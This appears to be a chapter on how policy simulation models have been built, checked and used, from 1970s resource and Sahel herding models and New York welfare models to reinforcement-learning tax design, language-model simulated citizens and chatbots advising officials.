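The modellers had also overruled their own output. With fast growth in both population and the economy, the model projected that the United States would use 206 million tons of copper between 1968 and 2020, two-thirds of the world's known 1970 reserves. For 10 of the 19 minerals studied, known world reserves would not meet demand. According to Ridker's report, higher prices would bring in new supplies and substitutes, and mineral shortages were no serious threat to living standards. Meadows and Robinson attribute this conclusion to optimism.

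The optimists were right about copper. Since 1970 the world has mined more than twice the reserves known then, and today's known reserves are about three times as large as those of 1970. Known reserves are the ore that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so comparing them with 50 years of demand is a poor test of scarcity. Ridker's judgement was better than his model here, much as DRI's forecasters were right to reject an interest rate of 34 percent. But a model that needs this much correction can't be the main evidence for the conclusion.

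The model hardly affected what happened to the advice. On 17 March 1972, during the presidential primaries, newspapers reported that the commission wanted more liberal abortion laws. President Nixon went out of his way to disown it.

### The mistyped decimal point

Ridker's team at least knew when it disagreed with the computer's results. Meadows and Robinson describe a worse case, from a model of about 200 equations that Donella and Dennis Meadows had worked on, probably World3, judging by its size and date. Somebody had typed a decimal point in the wrong place, and the output wobbled noticeably.

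The modellers didn't suspect an error and explained "with great ease" how a particular combination of assumptions produced the wobbles. Their explanation was plausible but entirely wrong, and it stood for several months until a critic from outside the group found the typing mistake. Luckily, correcting the mistake didn't change the model's main conclusions.

The people explaining the model were able and knew it well, but a model with many feedback loops allows so many explanations that at least one will usually fit any curve. A language model can likewise give a convincing reason for an answer that has another cause.

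The modellers could have caught the mistake sooner by cutting the loop that supposedly caused the wobbles and checking whether they stopped, which would have taken an afternoon. An official who hears a good explanation of a surprising result can ask what change to the model would make the result go away, and ask to see that run.

This is practical only if the model is small enough for someone to find the loop. Some of the nine models were far too big. One contained about 80,000 numbers, and Meadows and Robinson thought the chance of detecting a misplaced decimal point in such a program was nearly zero. They judged only two of the nine clear enough to check thoroughly, one of which was a model of the Sahel.

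### Aid and the herders of the Sahel

The Sahel is the dry belt of Africa south of the Sahara. In the early 1970s a drought there killed thousands of people and a large share of the livestock. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid MIT about $1 million to study the region's long-term prospects. For this study, Anthony Picardi, a graduate student who had learned modelling from Forrester, simulated the nomadic herders of the Tahoua region of Niger, an area about the size of Kentucky.

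Sanderson (1992) describes the model in full in *Simulation Models of Economic, Demographic, and Environmental Interactions*. Rain and grazing determine the quality of the pasture. If the animals eat more than grows back, the soil deteriorates. Poorer soil can support fewer animals, so a herd of the same size does more damage the following year. The land recovers when grazing eases, but much more slowly than it declined.

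Each family owns its animals, which serve as food, savings, wedding payments and insurance against drought, but nobody owns the pasture. A family that adds a cow gets all the milk and bears only a small part of the damage to the pasture. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons.

Picardi first ran the model from 1920 to find out why the losses had been so heavy. Droughts of similar severity had struck roughly every 30 years, so the weather alone didn't explain the losses. In the model, years of good rain had let the herds grow too large, and the drought determined only the timing of the crash. He then tested the effects that aid had already had and those it might have in the future.

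| What Picardi simulated | What happened in the model |
|---|---|
| The wells, veterinary care and public health work of earlier decades, compared with a past without them | With them, more people died in the drought and the land ended up worse |
| Withdrawing all three gradually by 2020 | More people, more animals and less desert than if they continued |
| Higher cattle prices, taxes on animals or shorter stays on the pasture | Damaged land, starvation and people leaving |
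| Limiting the herd every year to what the land could support | Better land, but some years of mass slaughter followed by hunger |
| Steadier herd limits, with bought feed in bad years | The swings stopped, but the feed sometimes cost more than the slaughtered animals were worth |
| Herd limits, feed, veterinary care and education together | Higher incomes and less desert |
| The same package plus health care, nutrition and family planning | Better land, but a much smaller rise in incomes |

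Aid did harm in the model because it removed the limits on growth without increasing the pasture's capacity to recover. Wells opened more land and let herds stay longer, and vets kept more animals alive. When the rain failed, larger herds and more people depended on soil that was already in worse condition.

This doesn't show that the herders would have been better off without aid. Picardi compared the number of people alive after the drought and the state of their land, but not the years of life that public health work gave people before the drought. As Sanderson says, one could hardly recommend raising death rates. Picardi's most successful package also includes veterinary care, so a fairer reading of his advice is that aid to herders needs to come with limits on herd size.

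Officials could have worked this out for themselves, because the model was unusually easy to follow. It had about 110 equations, all printed and explained in words in an appendix. It represented herders' decisions and animals' births and deaths much as people already think about them. Picardi had also tested it by varying every uncertain number, the rainfall and the length of the simulation. Meadows and Robinson found his tests among the best in their sample. The other well-tested model was also a doctoral thesis, and they remarked that graduate students seemed to face higher standards than professors.

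### What the aid agency did with it

According to Picardi, USAID paid for only half a dozen copies of the study, forbade MIT to publish it at MIT's own expense, and refused to send it to field offices in Africa. He believed the agency had wanted a quick technical fix, preferably one that American companies could sell.

Some of the agency's staff in Niger, however, complained to the writer Thurston Clarke that overpaid students had arrived knowing little about the country and needed interpreters. Jim Livingston, who ran the agency's farming programme there, told Clarke that "at least a dozen glaring errors" made the report useless. Picardi replied that four of the five MIT visitors spoke fluent French, and that officials in seven government departments had welcomed the discussions.

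Meadows and Robinson print both versions and don't choose between them. But even Livingston, Picardi's opponent, said that USAID had told him to throw away the preliminary report and not to consult it. If the report contained a dozen errors, USAID could easily have listed them, because the documentation was clear.

Picardi and a colleague published their argument in a 1976 article, and other researchers also blamed the herders' shared pasture. Ecologists later found serious problems with this account. The geographer Matthew Turner reports in *Misunderstandings of Sahelian land use ecology* that rainfall is the main reason vegetation changes from year to year, and that the region's grasslands have proved resilient to drought and grazing. When researchers clipped plants in experiments, production didn't fall much unless they removed a great deal of growth throughout the rainy season. Lasting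 damage occurs mainly around villages and towns where animals graze all year.

Picardi's main policy therefore looks doubtful. Turner warns that smaller herds may make matters worse if the remaining animals gather around market towns. Herd size matters less than whether herders can keep moving. He notes that governments in the region liked the overgrazing theory because it supported their efforts to settle nomads and restrict their movements. Much of the Sahel has become greener since the 1980s, as the rains improved and farmers protected young trees, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which damaged land recovers very slowly.

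The advice about wells may still be right, because a well that keeps animals in one place all year could cause the local damage that ecologists do find. But Picardi thought that an outside authority would probably have to enforce herd limits. A government that followed his advice would have forced poor families to slaughter their animals because of an assumption about grass that nobody had tested properly.

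The model's clarity let other people find the assumption that mattered, though it didn't make the model right. Nobody could have done the same with Ridker's. USAID would have served the herders better by paying for a few years of grazing trials than by suppressing the report.

### Advice that clients already liked

USAID was much happier with TEMPO, another of the nine models, which showed governments of poor countries that population growth could hold back their economies. In TEMPO, spending on family planning promptly lowered birth rates in direct proportion to the amount spent, whereas in Picardi's model a family planning programme reduced births by only 10 percent.

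Meadows and Robinson found throughout their sample that policies the modeller or the client favoured worked "with wondrous efficiency". In one model, money for farming raised harvests immediately and without diminishing returns. Modellers also tested faster technical progress, more fertiliser and more government, but not the opposite changes.

A test of this kind can hardly fail. If a modeller assumes that a programme works and then runs the model with more of it, the good result just repeats the assumption. Running the model with less of the programme, or with half the assumed effect, would show how much the result depends on that assumption.

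Sanderson describes a later model of Costa Rica from RAPID, a programme that USAID had funded for two decades to show officials the harm population growth does. The model projected that inefficient logging would exhaust the country's commercial forests in 2003 if birth rates stayed high and in 2004 if they fell. With more efficient logging, the forests would last until 2013 in either case. Better logging would thus add about ten years and lower birth rates at most one, but the model was meant to promote smaller families. It also assumed that nobody would replant and left out most of what a government might do. Costa Rica later began paying landowners to keep their trees, and its forest cover has grown.

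Modellers sometimes get results they didn't want. Peter House and Edward Williams, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, thought that predictions of doom underrated society's ability to adapt. They built a model to show this, and assumed that pollution control was automatic, politicians never quarrelled and everybody knew about problems at once. The simulated country still failed to adapt well, because the remedies took time and cost money. This result deserves some attention because most of the assumptions favoured the opposite one. But House and Williams used hypothetical numbers, so their model can't be used to estimate how much danger a government is in.

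Of the nine models, clients used three roughly as the modellers had intended, at least for a while. All three dealt with fairly narrow, short-term matters, such as whether the World Bank should pay for wells or canal linings in Mexico. Clients dropped the three models that looked furthest ahead, which were Ridker's, Picardi's, and House and Williams's. Good documentation made no obvious difference. The World Bank used the Mexican farming model even though it was never adequately documented, and USAID didn't use Picardi's model even though its documentation was clear from the start.

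Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and the unused models also recommended changes that were harder to make. For example, changing an irrigation budget is easier than telling an aid agency that its past work did harm. But the pattern suggests that clarity isn't enough to get surprising advice used if officials first see it in a finished report.

### Building the welfare model with officials

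One possible remedy is for the officials to help build the model, as residents of Concord did with Alfeld's small models. A team from the University at Albany tried this with welfare in New York State in 1997 and 1998. Congress had just replaced open-ended federal support for poor families with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which generally stops after five years. New York's constitution requires the state to provide for its poor, so the state and its counties would have to support families whose federal assistance had run out.

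*Using Group Model Building to Inform Welfare Reform Policy-Making in New York* (Zagonel, 2003) describes how welfare managers in Cortland, a small rural county, met the modellers for four full days between February and April 1997. The managers chose the problem on the first day, worked out the model's structure over the next two and saw it run on the last. The team began with tiny, deliberately faulty models so that the managers would start correcting them.

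Managers in the three participating counties would not accept a generic model and wanted to see their own numbers in it. This demand was sensible, but it checked only part of the model. The results also depended on curves showing, for example, how much worse a service works when too many people need it. At a meeting in Dutchess County, officials drew only five of these curves directly, and the modellers worked out the rest by analogy.

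The combined model had 642 equations. *Group Model Building to Support Welfare Reform Part II* (Allers, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) used it to compare two plans for Dutchess. In one, the welfare department spent 10 percent more per client on its own services. In the other, organisations across the county also spent more on preventing poverty and on helping people stay in work. The department's plan reduced the number of people on welfare but did little to reduce the total number in the system, which includes people in insecure jobs. The county-wide plan reduced both.

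These differences were tiny, with the total staying between about 7,380 and 7,560 cases in every run, a range of less than 2.5 percent. The county-wide plan also paid for more services, so it should have done better. The runs assumed that the economy would stay steady and that clients would behave as they had in the past, but the number of families on welfare nationwide roughly halved within five years of the 1996 law. Errors in those assumptions could easily have changed the total by more than the difference between the plans.

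### When more help makes things worse

The project's most surprising result is easier to see in a much smaller model. *Misattribution in Welfare Dynamics* (Richardson, Andersen and Wu, 2002) reduces the system to two main stocks: families on welfare and families who have left it for a first, often temporary, job. After about ten months in that job, a family either moves into secure work or returns to welfare.

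Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues report that the modellers raised support by 20 percent at each stage. Extra support for families on welfare helped them find work faster, but after five years there were more families on welfare and more in the system as a whole. The same increase for families who had found work reduced both numbers.

The first policy backfired because more families returned to welfare when services were overloaded. It worked as officials expected once the modellers held the chance of returning constant. When they only weakened the link between overloading and returning, the number on welfare still settled at a higher level.

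Some made-up figures show how strong the link has to be. Suppose that each month 50 new families enter the system and 100 families reach the end of a first job. Suppose also that extra support for families on welfare raises the second number to 120.

| | Families finishing a first job | Share returning to welfare | Families returning | Families leaving for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra support | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
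| Share returning stays the same | 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| Share returning rises a little | 120 | 55% | 66 | 54 |
| Share returning rises a lot | 120 | 65% | 78 | 42 |

In the third row, 54 families leave the system each month and only 50 enter it, so the total is falling. A caseworker may still think that the policy has failed, because more families are coming back. The policy backfires only in the last row, where fewer families leave than enter. The total then grows, the services become more crowded, and even more families return.

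With these figures, the turning point is a return rate of just over 58 percent. Above that, fewer families escape welfare than before, even though more have found work. The claim that overloaded services push the return rate this high is much stronger than the claim that they raise it, which nearly everybody would believe. A county could check the stronger claim by comparing return rates in crowded and quiet periods. The modellers had taken the curve from meetings with experts rather than from such records.

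If the claim is true, the mistake would be hard to notice. The welfare office would see more clients finding jobs, as intended, and then more families seeking help some months later. Richardson and colleagues warn that officials may blame the increase in families on something else. Officials might then spend even more on the policy that caused it.

### What the counties did

In September 1997, Cortland held a two-day conference for 45 people from 30 local organisations. After watching simulations of the county's model, they set up three task forces, on teenagers' life skills, child care and a jobs centre. They also agreed on five proposals costing $675,000 in total. The largest, at $200,000, would pay for case managers to work with employers and help people keep their jobs. This proposal fits the advice to support families after they find work.

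Dutchess officials said that the sessions brought several agencies together to plan, and that the model let them explore how different policies interact. Officials who might have thrown away a report on the same subject spent days arguing about the model's assumptions, a clear improvement on what happened to Picardi.

But agreement is weak evidence that a model is right. Zagonel points out that a model can be used to help people settle their differences or to represent reality for testing policies, and that these two aims can conflict. The people at the Cortland conference ran child care, job training and other local services, and the model indicated that the county needed more of these services, so they had good reason to like that conclusion whether or not it was true.

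Neither county's experience shows whether the advice worked, because nobody compared the two counties with similar ones that had not used the model. There is some evidence on one assumption, that help after people find work keeps them off welfare. The US government later ran randomised trials of twelve programmes meant to help people keep their jobs and move up, and only three clearly raised employment or earnings. Cortland's $200,000 may have been well spent, but that would have depended much more on how the case managers worked than on which stage of the system received the money.

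## Policies designed by AI in simulated economies

Forrester tried 11 programmes on his simulated city, and the Albany team compared two plans for Dutchess County. In both cases people decided what to test. Since 2020, AI researchers have built systems that also choose which policies to test and can try millions of them.

Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Researchers first program a small economy of simulated people. The learning system sets a policy, such as a list of tax rates. The simulated people respond, perhaps by working less, and the computer scores the result against a chosen objective. The system then adjusts the policy and repeats the process until the score stops improving.

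### The AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) used this method at the software company Salesforce to design an income tax. Four simulated workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The least skilled earns about 11 coins per house and the most skilled about 22. Each run lasts ten tax years, and the government returns all its revenue to the workers in equal shares. Because the workers also learn by trial and error, the researchers first trained them without taxes, then gradually raised the highest permitted rate from 10 to 100 percent.

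The objective was total income multiplied by equality, which is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. Compared with no taxes, the learned policy raised equality by 47 percent and cut income by 11 percent. Since 1.47 × 0.89 is about 1.31, the score rose by roughly 31 percent. The policy also beat the US federal tax rates of 2018 and a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula came second, and the AI's score was 16 percent higher. Saez's formula sets the tax rate at each income level:

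tax rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here G is the value the government places on an extra coin for people above that income, a describes how incomes are spread around that level, and e measures how much people cut their earnings when taxes rise.

The comparison favoured the AI because it was trained to maximise income times equality, which Saez's formula isn't designed to do. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison in a revised version. They tuned the formula to perform as well as possible and added a second objective, a measure of well-being that gives more weight to low earners. With four workers, the AI led by 12 percent on the original objective and 8 percent on the new one. With ten workers, it led by 8.6 percent and 2 percent.

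Governments usually charge higher rates on higher incomes, but the revised tax unexpectedly had its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with low rates just below and just above that range. A coin stands for $1,000, so the highest rates fall on the middle class. Zheng and colleagues wrote that the economy was too complex for anyone to explain the schedule intuitively. The best rates also changed when the most skilled workers started in a different part of the map. They took this as a sign that the method adapts well. It does, but an official would want a tax that suits her country, not one that depends on where simulated workers start.

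Part of the AI's lead comes from an assumption in Saez's formula that taxing one person doesn't change what another earns. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder makes her buy less wood and stone, so the poorest workers earn less from selling them. The usual statistical estimate of e was 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. If G is 0.3 and a is 2, the higher value lowers the formula's tax rate from 29 percent to 10 percent. This may be the simulation's most useful result, because economists could check whether something similar happens to the suppliers of real high earners.

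The researchers couldn't check this in their 2020 test with real people. They paid Americans on an online job site to play the game in groups of four, but switched trading off because they found no trading screen that people could use easily. They also divided the income cutoffs for the tax brackets by three because people produced less than the simulated workers. An AI-designed schedule did about as well as Saez's formula and the federal rates on income times equality, and better than no taxes. It beat all three on the measure that favours low earners. Real players blocked one another's way to the wood and stone, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

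Zheng and colleagues said they didn't endorse the schedule for a real economy, and the 2021 follow-up *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* calls the work a proof of concept. The system did nearly reproduce Saez's tax rates in a very simple economy where theory gives the right answer. In the terms used for older models, that is good verification of the search, but it gives little evidence about whether the simulated workers resemble real ones.

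### Democratic AI

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, trained a system to win votes rather than choosing an economic objective themselves. They used a four-player game. In each round, players decide how many of their coins to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60 percent, and a rule determines how it is divided.

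The learned rule competed with three standard ones. If one player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while three players have 2 coins each and put in both, the pool grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | How it divides the pool | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins that players put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

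Under the last rule, the rich player gets back half of what she put in. In the experiments, rich players' contributions stayed flat while poorer players learned to give more, and this left less for everyone to share.

The researchers collected about 4,000 records of individual players from earlier games and trained neural networks to play and vote like those players. A learning system then searched for the rule that won the most simulated votes. New people played under that rule and a rival rule, voted for the one they wanted to play again, and earned real money. The researchers added the new data and repeated the process.

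The final rule also rewards players according to the share of their own coins they put in, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half. It won 66 percent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 percent against the libertarian one and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian one. When wealth was most unequal, it won only 47 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from an even split.

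Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees who divided the pool, paying them £2 for every vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule to the referees' divisions by 63 percent to 37 percent. The referees had given poor players too little credit for contributing a large share of what they had.

This evidence is much stronger than the tax study's, because fresh participants with money at stake chose the policy over serious alternatives. The rule is also easy to inspect, since it depends only on what players contribute in that round. But a half-hour game leaves out employers, inheritance and ways to hide income. The researchers also acknowledged that winning votes is a debatable objective when three poor players can outvote a rich one.

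### How a search finds a simulator's mistakes

In another experiment, Koster and colleagues replaced the imitations of real people with simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings, and left the rest of the design process unchanged. When wealth was unequal, the resulting rule paid mostly the three poorer players and neglected the rich one. This looks like a sensible way to win an election, since the poorer players had three of the four votes.

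Then 736 real people tried both rules. Under the one designed with self-interested players, the rich player soon stopped contributing, the pool shrank, and the poorer players lost as well. Overall, 57 percent preferred the rule based on imitations of people. When players started with equal wealth, the two rules did about equally well. The self-interested players were therefore a good enough model of people in equal groups, but for unequal groups they led the search to a rule that real people wouldn't sustain.

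A powerful search tends to do this because it ranks policies only by their simulated scores. If a mistake in the simulator makes a bad policy look excellent, that policy goes to the top of the list. A made-up tax shows how a wider search can then lead to a worse choice. Without tax, a country earns 100 coins. At a tax rate t, the government collects

revenue = 100 × t × (1 − t)^e

where e is again the strength of people's response. The true value is 1, but the simulator uses 0.25.

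| Tax rate | Revenue in the simulator | Real revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 16 |
| 40% | 35 | 24 |
| 60% | 48 | 24 |
| 80% | 53 | 16 |
| 90% | 51 | 9 |

A cautious official who considers only rates up to 40 percent will choose 40 and collect 24 coins, nearly the real maximum of 25. A machine that can try every rate will choose 80 percent, which raises only 16. The simulator is wrong by 3 coins at 40 percent and by 37 at 80 percent. No country in the example has ever charged 80 percent, so there is no data to reveal the error. Random errors also inflate the winning score when the best of many options is picked, but the error here is systematic, so more simulation runs won't remove it.

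The remedy is to test the chosen policy on real people and correct the simulator where it failed, as Koster and colleagues did in their main experiment. This is easy in an online game, but a finance ministry can't run a brief trial of an 80 percent tax. It would do better to limit the search to rates not far beyond those some country has already charged.

### Machine search in the older models

Researchers have since applied automatic search to both world models, so a machine's choices can be compared with a modeler's. In *Modern Nonlinear Optimization Techniques for Optimal Control of System Dynamics Models*, Vierhaus, Fügenschuh and colleagues (2015) searched Forrester's World2 and found a policy that scored significantly better than his published route to a stable world and required no more intervention by their measure. So Forrester had missed better options even if every equation in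 his model was right.

Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026), in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*, did the same with World3, whose developers had set their scenarios by hand and left most possible policies unexamined. The new search takes minutes on one processor core. Because people disagree about what the world should aim for, Costa-Alves and colleagues traced the trade-off between human welfare and ecological footprint instead of naming one best policy. The policies they found invest less in industry than the standard run does. This resembles the advice of 1972, but it isn't independent support because it comes from much the same equations.

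Using a machine to search for policies would also have improved Forrester's urban study in one way, because a machine has no favourite programme, whereas modellers often test more of what they already like. But people would still have had to write the equations, choose the objective and list what the policy could change. A search of Forrester's model that rewarded only employment and low taxes would probably also have recommended demolishing cheap housing, perhaps more of it than he did. The model doesn't track people after they leave the city, and Kadanoff's objection to Forrester's goals would apply to the machine's goals as well.

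In Jarzynka's test, slum clearance did almost nothing once she separated habitable homes from uninhabitable ones. This suggests that an optimiser searching Forrester's version could easily have built its policy on the flaw, since nothing would have led it to make that distinction. Forrester could at least say why he expected clearance to work, so critics could challenge his reasoning. An optimiser gives only a policy and a score, and its users have to work out the reason afterwards. The mistyped decimal point showed how easily clever people can find a reason for a result that came from an error.

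Critics can also use automatic search to find the smallest change in a model's assumptions that would reverse its advice. Vermeulen and de Jongh looked for such changes in World3 in 1976, and modern computers make this far easier. An agency that pays for an automatic search for the best policy should probably pay for this search too.

### Simulated people made from language models

The simulated people in early studies were simple and had no information about anything outside their simulation. By 2023, some researchers had begun to replace them with language models, which can play a teacher or a shopkeeper and respond to a policy described in ordinary words.

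In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) created 100 simulated workers with ages, jobs and skills based on US census data. A worker might be an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. One small language model chose every worker's hours and also acted as the planner who set their taxes. The planner's taxes raised the simulation's measure of welfare by 93 percent over the federal rates. A schedule found by starting from the AI's solution and trying nearby rates raised it by 114 percent. The researchers claim in their summary to improve on Saez's approach, but in their results the Saez schedules did better in both economies tested.

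Another reason for caution about the 93 percent gain is that much of it could come from finding taxes that the language model called satisfactory, without anyone earning more. That model judged whether each worker was satisfied with the tax, and the researchers set the penalty so that being wrong about one tax bracket halved a worker's well-being, which means that removing the penalty doubles it. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its own language-model planner beat Saez's formula, so the two simulations' results conflict, and simulating more workers won't show which is right.

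In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) simulated policies against harms from AI in the media. Members of the public had suggested 31 actions against political manipulation, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. These can be combined in just over 2 billion (2³¹) ways. A language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if a set of actions were in force, then rated how severe the harm still was. A genetic algorithm searched for better sets by mixing the best ones found so far and making random changes.

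The answer depended heavily on what the search rewarded. The table gives averages for three kinds of harm.

| What the search rewarded | Actions chosen | Fall in severity (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Less harm and low cost | 3 | 1.67 |
| Less harm, low cost and public support | 1 | 1.28 |

Eight extra actions produced a further fall of only 0.09 points. When the search did not include cost, it also selected actions that the researchers considered illegal or technically impossible, such as a government ban on using AI to misrepresent facts.

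Barnett and colleagues compared the ratings with those of 109 people. The correlations were 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 is perfect agreement. These are respectable results for the ratings, but they don't show whether the rewritten stories are realistic. If the language model incorrectly predicts that labels stop manipulation, it will write a story in which they do, and people will correctly rate that story as less severe. The researchers say they measured perceived harm, and they offer the results as a starting point for discussion.

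### How well the simulated people match real ones

Researchers have compared language models with people most thoroughly in survey experiments, where some participants read a message and others don't. The models' predictions can appear very accurate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such comparisons, cites correlations of about 0.85 to 0.94 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the effects measured in 70 experiments.

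Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) re-examined those predictions in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* They counted a match when the predicted effect was reliably within a fifth of a standard deviation of the real one. GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 comparisons. Because most of the real effects were small, always predicting "no effect" would have matched 72, including 42 of the 58 that GPT-4 matched.

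GPT-4 did better than guessing, however. It matched 16 comparisons where "no effect" failed, while a model that ignored the messages would have matched one or two. When Shao and colleagues rescaled its predictions, the matches rose to 76. GPT-4 was much better at ranking messages than at estimating the size of their effects, so its predictions are useful for drawing up a shortlist but not for setting a budget.

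An official cannot apply the same correction to every model either. Shao and colleagues also had a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, take part in two experiments that told people how many others care about climate change. Real participants' beliefs about what others think and do moved by 0.351 standard deviations, while the model's answers moved by 0.065, less than a fifth as much.

Simulated answers can also look realistic when the policy effects estimated from them are wrong. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three older, cheaper language models imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard statistical methods fitted to real data, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large.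 Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers usually increased these errors. For environmental action, one model's average error rose from 8 to 44 points on a 100-point scale.

The census data in the tax simulation therefore give little reassurance. They make the workers' starting incomes realistic, but a tax planner needs to know how people change their hours when taxes change, and Karten and colleagues didn't compare the simulated workers' responses with those of real workers.

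Li and Ji also found that the correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.39 to 0.75 in one model's simulated people, depending on the prompt, but only 0.11 among real people. An optimiser could easily exploit this error. If it searched for the cheapest way to cut emissions in the simulated population, it would probably favour advertising, because persuading simulated people also changes their habits.

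### What these tools are good for

These tools can still be useful to a government. People consider few policies and tend to pick from familiar ideologies, while an automated search can combine features that rarely appear together. The redistribution rule in the voting study combined help for the poor, which an egalitarian might want, with strictness toward free riders, which a libertarian might want. People who were trained and offered money to find a popular rule came up with less popular ones.

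Simulated people can also find loopholes before real ones do. In the tax study, simulated workers learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which cut their total tax bill. Nobody had programmed them to do this. A tax office can confirm such a loophole with a calculator, so the discovery is useful even if the simulated workers are otherwise unrealistic.

Newer systems let officials examine a simulation as well as its final answer. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) lets policymakers interrupt a simulation, try different policies from the same point and read the reasons that individual simulated people give. Those reasons may not be what produced the behaviour, but a strange one can help an official spot a bad assumption. *PolicySim* (2026) describes a simulated social network for testing how a platform's interventions affect users before the platform tries them on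 real people.

These tools are most convincing when their policies work on real people. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) studied a shared resource that lasts only if recipients give enough back. They again trained simulated players on human behaviour and let a system search for a way to allocate the resource. With real players, the system's rule produced more for the group than giving freely to everyone or rewarding only those who cooperated. It was more generous when the resource was plentiful, and it temporarily gave less to people who kept everything. The rule is simple enough that a fishing cooperative could understand it, debate it and try it for a season.

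## Language models as advisors to officials and legislators

In *Administrative Law and AI’s Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese describes asking ChatGPT whether the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should tighten its limit on ozone in outdoor air. The answer was yes, and when he pressed for a number, it was 60 parts per billion instead of 70. The replies were clear and confident, and came with plausible reasons. Other language models gave similar results, because they can draw on the many arguments people have written about the ozone limit. The number was not new, since EPA's outside scientific advisers had recommended a limit between 60 and 70 in 2014.

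The head of EPA could not lawfully cite this answer as her only reason for a new limit. American courts overturn an agency's decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that conflicts with its own evidence. EPA would have to explain its choice and show that it had reviewed the research on ozone and health and considered alternatives, including keeping the limit at 70. The Clean Air Act also requires it to consult a scientific committee.

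Coglianese doesn't think the law bars AI from policy decisions. An agency can rely on a tool it has validated, and he thinks refusing to use one that clearly beats human judgement would itself be unlawful. If a tool sorts thousands of applications, the agency can count its mistakes and compare them with its staff's. But EPA sets basically one national limit per pollutant, so nobody can count how often ChatGPT gets such limits right. Officials who consulted it would still have to do much the same analysis as they would without it.

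That analysis can use models too, but of a kind that critics can take apart. EPA publishes the code of its main air-quality model, which calculates ozone levels from emissions, weather and chemistry, and scientists can compare the results with readings from monitors. A simple version of the next step, from ozone to health, is

deaths avoided per year = deaths per year × effect of each part per billion × fall in ozone

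Suppose a city has 8,000 deaths a year, each part per billion of ozone raises deaths by 0.05 percent, and a stricter limit would cut average ozone by 4 parts per billion. The limit would then prevent 8,000 × 0.0005 × 4 = 16 deaths a year. Someone who thinks the effect is half as large gets 8, and someone who thinks ozone does no harm at the city's present levels gets none. They disagree only about the size of ozone's effect, and they can look for evidence on it. ChatGPT's recommendation of 60 doesn't include an estimate they could dispute in this way.

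The chatbot's answer also doesn't show what objective it reflects, so nobody could tell from it whether it was a compromise between health and cost. EPA couldn't lawfully use such a compromise, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not weigh costs when it sets these limits.

Air-quality models also sometimes give surprising results. In some city centres, they predict that cutting nitrogen oxides from traffic will raise ozone at first, because fresh exhaust contains a gas that destroys ozone. Scientists could trace this prediction to particular chemical reactions and check it against weekend data from Los Angeles, where there were fewer trucks and often more ozone on weekends.

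Coglianese compares chatbots to opinionated taxi drivers, but the comparison is becoming less accurate for AI systems that can write and run a calculation like the one above. Still, if EPA put such a calculation in its record, the limit would rest on the calculation and the studies behind it, not on the AI's confident paragraph.

### What officials use chatbots for

AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* examines government chatbots in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, using public registers of AI tools, freedom of information requests and press reports. Many answer questions from the public, while others do research, summarise documents and suggest ideas for officials. In the summer of 2025, over 6,000 people used Redbox, the British government's in-house tool, sending 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. By October the government was closing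 it, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free.

The registers list tools but not what officials type into them. New Scientist obtained seven prompts from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked which podcasts to appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected wider requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots. He gives one his unsorted thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the reply, and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry said he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

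Official rules mostly treat AI as an assistant. Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the media (Hosford, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, 2026). Australia's industry department says it uses AI to support staff, and never for decisions affecting people without human oversight (APS AI Tracker, *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*). In November 2026 Downing Street admitted that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft of a prime minister's speech, but the government said nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026).

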